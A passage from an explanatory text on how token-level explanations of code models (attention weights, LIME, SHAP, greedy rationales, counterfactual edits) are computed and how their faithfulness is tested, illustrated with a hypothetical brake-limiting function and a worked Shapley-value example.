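
1. What is the person trusting the model to do, and what would a mistake cost them? If it would cost nothing, the claim is not about trust.
2. Did the researchers measure trust, or only how often people accepted the output?
3. Would people's trust fall if the model became less reliable but the explanations looked just as convincing?
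4. What evidence shows that the explanation is faithful for this model and this kind of code?
5. Could this person recognise a bad reason, and would a good one show that the output has the property they need?

The answer to the last part of the fifth question is no for the highlighted comparisons in the brake function, even if the highlighting is faithful.

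## How are token-level explanations computed?

The highlighting on the brake function could come from several different calculations. Some tools read values from the model's internal calculations. Others change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. The methods also need different amounts of access to the model. A team that has the model's weights can use any of them, but a team that sends its code to a vendor's service may get back only text, perhaps with token probabilities.

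### Attention weights

Nearly all current code models are transformers, a type of neural network. In each layer, the model updates the list of numbers for a token by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights are the proportions of this mixture. When a model processes `101` in the brake function, it might take 50% of the mixture from `>`, 30% from `request` and 20% from everything else. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights.

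A display needs one number per token, so a tool has to combine the attention weights. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting code as a model generates it. The tool averages the attention weights that later tokens give each generated token, both for each head separately and for all heads together. A tool that used only the last layer could highlight different tokens.

Collecting attention weights takes almost no extra computation because, as *Follow-up Attention* (2022) notes, the model already computes them while producing its output. But it requires access to the model's internals. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) points out that this rules out the leading commercial models, and uses a method based on changing the input instead.

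A large attention weight may also have little to do with a token's meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models put much of their attention on the first token of a text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the order of processing. In a generator, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is available to all the others but receives nothing from them. During training, it becomes a place to put surplus weight. A display of raw weights could therefore highlight the start of a prompt even if the first word carries little meaning.

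Researchers have debated whether attention explains a model's output since at least *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which found that attention weights in an older type of network agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. Most of those other measures come from changing the input.

### Removing pieces of the input

If deleting a word from the prompt changes the output, the output depended on that word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods share this principle and differ in three choices: how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score.

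The simplest method removes one piece of the input at a time. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) applies this method to models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. It deletes each word of a regulation in turn and measures how much the script's log probability changes. A positive score means the word made the script more likely, and a negative score means it made the script less likely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also compares the probability of a response with and without the information from one token. Both methods need the model's probabilities as well as its text.

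Removing one piece at a time can miss pieces that affect the output. If a prompt gives the range "0 to 100" twice, deleting either copy alone may change nothing, so both would score zero even though the output depends on having one of them. Many methods therefore also remove pieces in combination.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this for one prediction at a time:

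1. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output, such as the probability that the code is defective.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results, with a starting value and a fixed amount for each word that is present. These amounts are the scores.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, and it limits the number of words in the formula so that a person can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one message showed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure: high scores for words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in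 the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a fairly simple model's prediction from 5,000 altered copies, but about ten minutes to explain a prediction by a neural network that classified images. The formula is also only an approximation. It adds a fixed amount for each token, so it can't express a rule such as "flag the function only if both of these tokens are present".

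In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all produce scores that are meant to add up to the model's output. They proved that only one way of assigning such scores has three desirable properties. The scores, together with a base value, must add up exactly to the output. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score must not fall. The scores that meet these conditions are Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee called their approach SHAP. LIME's usual weighting of the copies doesn't produce Shapley values, but they found one that does and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

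### A Shapley value worked by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) treats the pieces of a prompt as the team's members. It keeps the response to the full prompt, removes some of the pieces, generates a new response and measures how similar its wording is to the original. This similarity replaces the winnings, so the method needs only the text the model returns.

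Suppose a developer asks a generator for the brake function with a prompt made of three pieces: A is "clamp" (force a number into a range), B is "0 to 100" and C is "please". The similarity of the new output to the original is 0.6 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 1.0 with A and B together. The empty prompt scores 0, and adding C never changes the score.

The Shapley value of piece i in a prompt of n pieces is:

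```
φ(i) = sum, over every set S of pieces without i, of

       |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!
       --------------------- × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )
                n!
```

Here v(S) is the similarity when only the pieces in S are in the prompt, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The bracket on the right is how much the similarity changes when piece i is added to S. The fraction weights that change by the chance that, if the pieces were added to the prompt one at a time in a random order, exactly the pieces in S would be there just before piece i is added.

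There are four sets without A:

| Pieces already there | Similarity without A | Similarity with A | Gain from A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1/3 |

A's gains, each multiplied by its weight, add up to a score of 0.7. B adds 0.2 when A is absent and 0.4 when A is present, for a weighted score of 0.3. C never adds anything, so it scores 0. The scores add up to 1.0, the similarity for the full prompt.

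A's Shapley value is 0.7 because it includes half of what A and B add by appearing together. Alone, A reaches 0.6 and B reaches 0.2, but together they reach 1.0, which is 0.2 more than the sum. Neither piece produces this extra 0.2 alone, and the Shapley calculation gives each of them half. Removing one piece at a time would instead give A 0.8 and B 0.4, because it counts the whole extra 0.2 for both.

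### Why exact scores are expensive

Each piece can be in the prompt or out of it, so n pieces make 2ⁿ different prompts, and the model must run once on each. Three pieces need 8 runs, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Testing every combination of tokens in a 200-token prompt is infeasible.

Sampling avoids most of this work. A program can put the pieces in a random order, add them one by one, record what each contributes, and repeat this with new orders. In the example, A contributes 0.6 in half of the orders and 0.8 in the other half, so the average over 100 random orders would typically be within about 0.01 of the exact 0.7. With twenty pieces, 100 orders take about 2,000 runs instead of a million. The number of orders needed depends mainly on how much a piece's contribution varies from order to order.

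TokenSHAP samples sets of pieces instead of orders, and always includes the prompts with exactly one piece missing. Each piece's score is the average similarity of the prompts with it minus the average of those without it. These averages do not use the exact Shapley weights. With the fewest samples, TokenSHAP uses only the prompts with one piece missing. In the example, their similarities are 0.2 without A, 0.6 without B and 1.0 without C. A would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, B 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and C 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The order is right, but the range now seems irrelevant and "please" seems to work against the output. TokenSHAP rescales the scores afterwards, so a reader should treat them as a ranking. The distortion is smaller in long prompts where most single deletions change little.

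When Vitale and colleagues ran TokenSHAP on code-generation prompts, it needed about 142 altered prompts per explanation. An explanation took 51 seconds and cost about 1.5 US cents with GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, and took 58 seconds with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. That cost is affordable for one function but adds up for an agent that produces hundreds of outputs in a session.

Generators also complicate the calculation because their output varies from run to run. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that the scores may fail to add up as a result. Storing the first response to each altered prompt and reusing it solves this and saves runs, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look steadier than it is. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the noise, but it requires several times as many runs and still doesn't guarantee that the scores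 add up.

Deletion can also produce strange inputs. Without `101`, the second test in the brake function reads `if (request > )`, which isn't valid C. A detector may react to the broken syntax, in which case the engineer learns little about how it handled the intact function. The other two families of methods each have a way to deal with this problem.

### Greedy rationales

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) start with an empty input and add tokens until the model makes its original prediction again. They call the resulting set of tokens a rationale. Each token the model generates gets its own rationale.

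In one example, the model has predicted the word "bark", and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". The program tries adding each of the other words. The probability of "bark" is 0.13 with "hungry", 0.41 with "loud", and below 0.05 with "the" or "and". The program therefore adds "loud" and checks whether "bark" is now the model's most likely next word. If it is, the program stops. Otherwise, it tries each of the remaining words again. The method is greedy because it adds the best single word each time and never goes back, so it may miss a smaller set that would also work. Finding the smallest set for certain would take far too long.

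A rationale shows that a set of tokens is enough to produce the model's prediction, but not that those tokens are necessary, because a different set might also be enough.

Ordinary language models handle such fragments badly. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was given only the word "the" from somewhere other than the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Vafa and colleagues solved this by training the model further on texts with random words missing. They report that its predictions on complete texts did not get worse. However, the rationales describe the retrained model, so a team that used the original model would have to show that the rationales apply to that model too.

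In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) based a tool called CodeQ on greedy rationales for code. They retrained codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million weights, for 60,000 steps. When the model predicted `else` in a Python program, the rationale was "Python", "if", "If", a line break, "self", "context" and "=". A programmer would expect the "if" but probably not the equals sign.

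This method needs the model's probabilities for the search and its weights for the retraining. Khati and colleagues chose it partly because it takes less computation than Kernel SHAP, which by their count needs about 3,048 runs to explain one prediction from 500 tokens. A greedy search for seven tokens among 500 takes more runs, nearly 3,500 (500 in the first round, 499 in the second, and so on), but it saves computation because the inputs never exceed seven tokens. Even so, explaining a function of sixty tokens takes sixty searches.

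### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the code that would have changed the model's prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of finding such edits for models that reviewed proposed code changes at Facebook. In one example, a model predicts that a change will slow the software down. The explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if the code had called `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. The developer can then investigate that call and set aside the rest of the change.

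To find an edit, the program blanks out a token and has a language model fill the gap, much as in CodeBERT's training, so that the altered code stays natural. The program then runs the reviewing model on the new version. If no single replacement changes the verdict, it takes the most promising candidates and replaces another token as well. The program needs only the verdict and its score, so it also works on closed models. The search took from about 30 seconds for small changes to ten minutes for very large ones.

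Cito and colleagues showed 30 predictions with their explanations to three engineers and researchers at Facebook. The participants found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. The study had no comparison group that saw the predictions alone, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. Participants often, and reasonably, rejected a prediction because the edit in its explanation made no sense. One participant pointed out that an edit that matched their expectations could confirm a mistaken belief.

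In a second test, the edits matched experts' written reasons in 10 of 11 cases. However, Cito and colleagues had started with 30 code changes and dropped those for which the program found no edit of five tokens or fewer. Many predictions may therefore have no short explanation of this kind.

Cito and colleagues require a counterfactual to change the correct answer as well as the model's prediction. Suppose a detector passes the brake function but flags it after someone renames `limit_brake_request` to `brake_request`. The new name doesn't change what the function returns, so the edit exposes a weakness in the detector. The program can't distinguish such an edit from a counterfactual because it doesn't have the correct answers. Cito and colleagues rely on the model being accurate enough for such edits to be rare, but an engineer who wants to use a detector in place of a review hasn't yet established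 that accuracy, so she would have to judge each edit herself.

More recent work uses a language model to write the whole altered text. In *iFlip* (2026), the language model proposes a new version and the model under study classifies it. If the classification hasn't changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again.

For generated code, which has no verdict to change, a developer can explore alternative tokens instead. TokenScope displays each token's probability and the other candidates for its position. A user can replace `return` with `print`, for example, and have the model continue from there. In the brake function, a developer could see whether `100` was almost as probable as `101`. Esmaeili acknowledges that the tool's need for token probabilities and attention weights limits its use with closed models.

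### What the scores measure

The scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 measure how much the generator's output depends on each piece of the prompt. The calculation doesn't take into account what the function is supposed to do, so a developer can't conclude from the 0.3 for "0 to 100" that the generator handled the range properly. Suppose the original function contained the faulty comparison with 101. TokenSHAP would compare every new output with that function and count an output that repeated the fault as more similar. If the generator had instead written 100 in the original and all the altered versions, the similarities and scores could be the same as they were with 101.

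To account for correctness, one could replace the similarity with a test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Vitale and colleagues decided against this for FeatureSHAP because the original and altered outputs may all fail, leaving no difference between their results. For example, if the faulty brake function and every version generated from an altered prompt failed a test with the input 101, every piece of the prompt would score 0.

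A low score for a requirement is ambiguous. As Vitale and colleagues note, the model may have ignored the requirement, or it may have produced the right code without needing it. A generator trained on thousands of percentage functions might produce the limits 0 and 100 from the words "clamp a percentage" alone. The developer has to check the code to find out which happened.

The scores are even less a measure of safety, because the danger from a request of 101 depends on what the next part of the controller does with it. The prompt doesn't mention that part, so no score for a piece of the prompt can reflect the danger.

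The scores also don't show what happened inside the model. Two generators that gave the same responses to all eight versions of the prompt would have identical scores, even if one copied the function from an example in its training data and the other worked out the comparisons from the range in the prompt. Attention weights do come from inside the model, but they describe how it mixed information at one stage of the calculation, and a token with a large weight may have had little effect on the final output.

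## Do token-level explanations show what the model relied on?

Suppose the display for the brake function highlights the word `limit` in the function's name. The display would look the same whether or not the detector relied on the name. If it did, the explanation is accurate and has revealed a flaw in the detector, so the engineer now knows not to trust the detector with functions that have reassuring names. If the detector relied on something else, the explanation is wrong, and she has learned nothing about the detector and should stop using the explanation method.

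Highlighting on the two comparisons is just as ambiguous, because an inaccurate explanation method can highlight them even when the detector didn't rely on them. Researchers have several indirect tests of whether highlighting shows what the detector relied on.

### Deletion tests

The most common test removes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes two widely used measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when those tokens are removed. Sufficiency is how well the model keeps its prediction when only those tokens remain. Researchers also call such measures fidelity.

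A deletion test needs to check whether blanking out the tokens an explanation highlights changes the output more than blanking out the same number of random tokens. Suppose the detector gives the brake function a 0.95 probability of being sound, and blanking out the two highlighted comparisons lowers this to 0.40. If blanking out as many random tokens lowers it to 0.45, the drop of 0.55 is only weak evidence that the comparisons mattered.

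Testing an explanation by deleting tokens requires a model that can handle damaged input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. A detector trained only on complete functions fails the second condition, because its confidence may drop when the code looks broken, whichever tokens are missing.

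Generators have the opposite problem, since their output may barely change after a deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that a model can write plausible text from memory after the relevant sentence is deleted. A deletion test would then rate a correct explanation as poor.

The test also favours methods such as LIME and SHAP, which compute their own scores by removing tokens. It mostly ranks methods against each other. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a new method scored best in all 40 deletion tests on two sets of questions, with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. It could still be wrong about much of what the models relied on.

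### How little of a program a model needs

Rabin and colleagues took sufficiency further by searching for a minimal input that keeps the model's prediction the same. They adapted delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still makes a program fail. Their tool cuts a program into chunks, looks for a smaller version that gets the same prediction, and repeats this with finer chunks until removing any single remaining token would change the prediction.

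The test covered four models. Code2Vec and Code2Seq predicted the names of Java methods, while a recurrent network and a small transformer looked for variables used in the wrong place in Python functions. Some tokens had to stay, for example because Code2Vec accepts only syntactically valid Java. Of the tokens that could be removed, the tool removed on average 62% for Code2Vec, 61% for Code2Seq, 94% for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer without changing the prediction. It removed about the same share when the prediction was wrong (65%) as when it was correct (63%), so a short explanation does not indicate that the model is right.

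One Python function contained an artificial mistake. It passed `mtime` to a call that needed `name`, before `mtime` had a value. The version of the function shrunk for the recurrent network kept the faulty call, while the version shrunk for the transformer kept the later line that gives `mtime` its value. A programmer might cite either clue, but both shrunken programs are nearly unreadable, and the models still found the mistake in them. Rabin and colleagues call these clues shortcuts, although they accept that the shortcuts capture real programming patterns.

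As in the `onCreate` example, deletion can't show what the models used when they had the whole program, and the shrunken programs were unlike anything in the training data. The models are also old, and each was trained on a single task. Rabin and colleagues suggested that training on many tasks might prevent such shortcuts, but left the question open.

### Planted input and harmless edits

Another test adds something that should not matter, such as the line `if (0) {}`, which does nothing, and checks that the explanation gives it a low score. Vitale and colleagues used planted noise to test FeatureSHAP. However, the model may still react to the addition. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) tested detectors on code with comments removed, comments added, an irrelevant line inserted or all names replaced. None of these edits changes what a program does, but they affected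 the detectors' predictions, and replacing the names had the largest effect overall. If an irrelevant line changes the prediction, an explanation that highlights it is correct. A tester therefore has to run the model with and without the addition before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a model relied on by planting a cue in its training data. If every defective example contains a certain comment and no sound example does, the model will probably learn to rely on the comment, and a faithful explanation should highlight it. This gives researchers a known answer to check explanations against, but only for a simple cue in a model built for the test.

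Harmless edits can also test whether an explanation is stable. The engineer could rename `request` to `demand` in the brake function and compare the two displays. Unlike deletion, these edits leave the code complete. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) used 11 kinds of edit and confirmed that they did not make the code less natural. *Towards Transparent AI* treats sensitivity to irrelevant variations as a sign of lower faithfulness, but this assumes that the model itself handles both versions the same way.

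Token-level explanations often don't show what the model relied on. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models did worse after edits such as reversing a comparison or rewriting a loop. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports better results for a detector based on a large language model. On one dataset, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, rose by 2.1% after edits. On another, the detector found more vulnerabilities but also raised more false alarms.

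These studies measured changes in predictions, which are a reason to be cautious about stability tests of explanations. If the detector's prediction changes after a renaming, a faithful explanation should probably change too, so an unchanged explanation would be suspect.

### When explanation methods disagree

If two methods highlight different tokens for the same output, at least one might be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve ways of scoring the words in a programming task. Six used attention weights, two deleted or replaced words, and four used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly.

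For each method, Kou and colleagues compared a model's top-ranked words with words that programmers had marked as important. They used a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no agreement and −1 is complete disagreement. For CodeGen-2.7B, an early code generator, agreement on the top five words ranged from −0.17 to 0.29 across methods. Depending on the method chosen, a researcher could therefore report that the model agreed somewhat with programmers or that it tended to pick different words on the same tasks.

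Results from defect prediction show another kind of disagreement. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) used LIME to explain why two classifiers predicted a defect in the same file of ActiveMQ, a messaging program. The inputs were measurements of the file, such as its complexity. LIME selected ten for each classifier, and only two were the same. Both explanations may have been accurate, because two models can make the same prediction in different ways. But a developer trying to learn what was wrong with the file would get two different answers.

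The dispute over attention in language research is partly about how to interpret such mismatches. *Attention is not Explanation* reported that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures, and critics took this as a reason not to treat the weights as explanations. Defenders replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Moreover, a mismatch counts against attention only if the other measure is accurate, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) cites work in which LIME, attention and several gradient methods disagreed with one another.

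Rabin and colleagues found that the code tokens their shrinking tool kept were often also those that received the most attention. On average, this was true of 64% of the kept tokens in Code2Vec, 73% in Code2Seq and 86% in the transformer. The transformer figure may overstate the overlap, since the tool had to keep every occurrence of the variables whether or not the transformer's prediction depended on it.

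Agreement between explanation methods is not reliable evidence either, because the methods can share a mistake. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside a language model with SHAP and three other methods. They then switched features off, or turned them up or down, and measured how the output changed. Even where the methods' scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, they agreed poorly with the measured effects. The experiment did not involve code, but it is a good reason not to accept a highlight on the brake function just because two tools produce it.

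### Do explanations point to the faulty lines?

For vulnerabilities, researchers often know which lines are faulty and can check whether an explanation highlights them. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten explanation methods on seven detectors this way, using only vulnerable code that the detectors had correctly flagged. The code came from SARD, a dataset of standard test cases, and Fan, a dataset drawn from real projects.

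A repair may not change the line where a vulnerability causes damage. In one example, a program reserves space for 50 characters and later tries to copy 99 characters out of it. The damage happens at the copying line, but the repair increases the reserved space to 100 characters and leaves that line unchanged. The copying line is therefore of little use to a detector that has learned to tell vulnerable programs from repaired ones.

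The results for LIME on a detector called SySeVR are typical of the problem. Each figure is for the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest:

| | SARD | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability after changing LIME's tokens | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| The same for random tokens | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Share of the tokens in the lines to be repaired that LIME found | 21% | 3% |
| The same for random tokens | 15% | 3% |
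| Highest possible share | 86% | 28% |

LIME did far better than chance at finding tokens that affected the detector's output, but little or no better than chance at finding the lines that needed repair. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. That is reasonable if the purpose is to locate vulnerabilities. But if the purpose is to learn what the detector relied on, a faithful explanation of a bad detector would have high fidelity and still cover the faulty lines poorly.

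Several of their other experiments suggest that the detectors were indeed bad. When they repaired vulnerable functions from SARD in ways the detectors had not seen in training, the detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of the repaired functions as safe. One detector, DeepWuKong, replaces variable names with labels such as `VAR1` and `VAR2` before it reads the code. Changing the order of the labels in one example made it misjudge both the vulnerable version and the repaired one. An explanation that highlighted `VAR2` there would look absurd to a programmer, but it might correctly show what the detector relied on.

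Cheng and colleagues also retrained some detectors on pairs of programs that differed almost only in the repaired lines, which should make a detector rely more on those lines. For the detector Reveal, the share of faulty lines that the explanation method GradCAM found rose from 40% to 68%, which suggests that GradCAM reflected a real change in the model. But GradCAM's fidelity score on the deletion test fell from 0.45 to 0.21, so the two measures gave conflicting results in this case.

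Cheng and colleagues say that both the detectors and the explanation methods may contribute to the poor coverage, but they don't establish how much each does. Labels are another source of error. Cheng and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 71% of the labels in existing real-world datasets are wrong. None of the seven detectors uses a large language model or even CodeBERT.

### Alerts that rest on irrelevant lines

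*UNTRUSTVUL* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied two of those seven detectors and two newer ones that use transformers, and collected about 115,000 correct alerts. In one example, a function opens a file without checking that the name doesn't lead to some other file. LineVul, which is based on CodeBERT, flagged the function with almost complete confidence. But it gave only 8% of its attention to the line that opens the file, and 27% to part of an error message. Another detector, SVulD, gave the dangerous line 32%, more than any other line.

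Tung and colleagues scored each alert by dividing the number of lines that were both highlighted and faulty by the number that were highlighted, faulty or both. They labeled an alert untrustworthy if its score was 0.5 or less. Between 64% and 93% of the alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The detectors' confidence was almost unrelated to the score, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.11. The threshold is strict, however. If a function has one faulty line and the explanation highlights that line and one other, the score is exactly 0.5 and the alert counts as untrustworthy.

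Developers don't know the faulty lines in advance, so the UntrustVul tool estimates whether the highlighted lines are relevant. It treats a line as irrelevant if it neither resembles lines from past vulnerabilities nor influences a highlighted line that does. It separated untrustworthy alerts from the rest with a score of 0.72 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could help a team decide which alerts to read sceptically, but it can't show that the brake function is safe, because it examines only alerts and the detector raised none there.

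Tung and colleagues did not test whether the highlighting was faithful. They assumed that attention weights, and GNNExplainer for the other two detectors, showed what the models relied on. One of their experiments gives this assumption some indirect support. They retrained models to ignore the irrelevant lines by inserting those lines into the training examples as code that never runs. UniXcoder's F1 score on one unfamiliar dataset rose from 0.28 to 0.38, compared with 0.29 for an earlier method that targeted only variable names and function calls. The retraining should have helped less if the highlighted lines had not affected the model's predictions, but training on more varied code may improve a detector anyway.

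### Do models and programmers attend to the same things?

Comparing explanations with programmers' attention also measures plausibility. In Kou and colleagues' study, two experienced programmers marked the important words in the descriptions of 1,138 Python tasks, about 7 of the 30 words in a typical description. The six models' attention generally matched these choices poorly.

The models at the two extremes were GPT-4, which solved 67% of the tasks, and CodeParrot, which solved fewer than 4%. When Kou and colleagues replaced words one at a time and looked at the five with the most influence, GPT-4's agreement with the programmers was 0.04 and CodeParrot's was 0.29. With ten words, the gap narrowed to 0.17 against 0.28. Someone who chose between these models by how closely their highlights matched a programmer's would have picked CodeParrot, despite its much lower success rate.

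*Follow-up Attention*, which tracked the eyes of 25 developers as they answered questions about code in Python, C++ and C#, found more similarity. The models attended to similar parts of the code but answered less accurately than the developers. The studies are not directly comparable, since Kou and colleagues looked at task descriptions rather than code. Still, a model can apparently be wrong even when it focuses on the same things as a programmer, and right when it does not.

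People's ratings have the same limitation. The 22 students in Kou and colleagues' study often preferred the highlights from SHAP to those from attention or gradients. Vitale and colleagues asked participants to rate the "faithfulness" of FeatureSHAP's scores, and the median was 3 for one example and 4 for some others. Participants could not see the model's reasoning, so their ratings reflected how well the scores matched their own.

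The newest generator in these comparisons is GPT-4, which is several generations old. The recent tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 used questions and mathematics rather than code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. A team can run some of the tests itself on a current code model. Rabin and colleagues' tool needs only the model's predictions, and it tried an average of about 240 to 355 altered versions of each program.

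### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Better models and methods might overcome the problems in these experiments. Some limits, however, follow from the mathematics of the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who asks how a model's output would respond to changes in one input feature. For example, would a higher income raise or lower the predicted chance of getting a loan? The user sees only the attribution scores. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

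- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does a gradient method called Integrated Gradients.
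- **The feature can vary continuously.** The baseline must also include values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- **The family of possible models is rich enough.** It must contain models that behave in any given way near the input and are bent freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the scores obeys

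```
sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1
```

Here sensitivity is the probability of noticing a behaviour the model has, and specificity is the probability of not reporting one it lacks, both in the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing. The proof works because a model's behaviour far from the input also affects the score, so for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the family has both.

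The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP scores for a particular trained model may still be reliable, but the user needs further evidence of that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both data tables and images. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, could do better on the tables but not on the images. Plain gradients are also an exception in theory, because they can reliably show whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change.

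Code doesn't fit the assumptions neatly, because tokens are not continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a token that is either present or absent has only two. Token-level explanations of the brake function still have a similar weakness. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the detector would flag a much worse limit, such as 150. SHAP, as usually applied to text, compares versions of the function with and without the token `101`, but never tries 150. Two detectors could give identical results for all those versions, and so have identical scores, even if only one of them would flag 150.

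*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. If a single group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature can't properly represent even a very simple function, although scores for groups of features can. This matters for code because tokens such as `>` and `101` have their effect together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model many times to answer it. The engineer who saw `limit` highlighted could give the function twenty other names and run the detector on each version. If the verdict changes, she knows, without having to trust the highlighting, that the detector depends on the name. If it never changes, she still has to test other values for the limit, because the detector may ignore the number as well.

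## Do other kinds of explanation do better?

Token highlighting on the brake function may be inaccurate, and even accurate highlighting doesn't show the engineer whether the function's output can exceed 100. Researchers have tried to improve on token highlighting by scoring larger pieces of text, by having the model generate a written explanation, and by examining the calculations inside the model.

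### Scoring larger units

Developers think about programs in terms of conditions, loops and requirements, not fragments such as `.factor` and `ial`. CodeQ, a tool that Khati and colleagues built on greedy rationales, is meant to explain predictions in developers' terms. It finds a small set of tokens that is enough to produce a prediction, then uses a parser to sort them into programming categories, so that `if` counts as a conditional and a comma as punctuation. Words in descriptions get grammatical labels such as noun or verb. CodeQ then combines the results of thousands of predictions to describe the model's general behavior instead of explaining one output.

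Khati and colleagues studied codeparrot-small, which completed Python code, and BART-large, which has 400 million weights and wrote tests for Java methods. As a programmer would hope, the method under test had the most influence on the test BART-large generated, with an average score of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for method signatures and 0.14 for the class.

Codeparrot-small looked less sensible. Khati and colleagues report that it relied on surface features such as indentation and punctuation far more often than on program logic. In one set of 100 prompts, punctuation appeared in the rationales about 37,000 times per run on average, compared with 328 times for conditionals and 261 for loops.

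However, these raw counts are weak evidence that the model neglects logic. Almost every line of a program contains punctuation, while many functions have no loop, so punctuation would lead the count even if the model had no preference for it. The median influence score was higher for loop tokens (0.092) and conditionals (0.070) than for punctuation (0.058). The most frequent category in that set, with about 180,000 appearances, was "errors", which probably covers unfinished code that the parser could not classify.

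Khati and colleagues also argue that grouping tokens turns a noisy signal into a clear one. They measured this with entropy, which is high when many different items are about equally common and low when a few items dominate:

```
H = − sum of p × log2(p), over all items
```

Here p is the share of each item, and H is in bits. Grouping tokens into categories lowered the entropy by 46.4%, 49.9%, 52.2% and 52.2% for four kinds of prompt, which the paper summarises as a reduction of over 50%. But merging items lowers entropy no matter which items are merged. For example, four equally common tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and pairing them at random lowers this to 1 bit, a 50% reduction. A fairer test would compare the programming categories with random groups of the same sizes.

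In a user study, 37 people (15 researchers and 22 students) marked the tokens they thought were responsible for the models' outputs. Khati and colleagues compared the marked tokens with CodeQ's rationales using the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for tests. If a person and the tool each picked seven tokens, a similarity of 0.074 would mean they agreed on about one.

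Khati and colleagues conclude that the models reason differently from developers. That may be true, but inaccurate rationales could produce the same figures. Eight of the ten outputs in the study were also wrong, so participants often had to guess why a model had made a mistake. Most participants (84%) agreed that CodeQ was useful for interpreting a model's output, but they had no other kind of explanation to compare it with.

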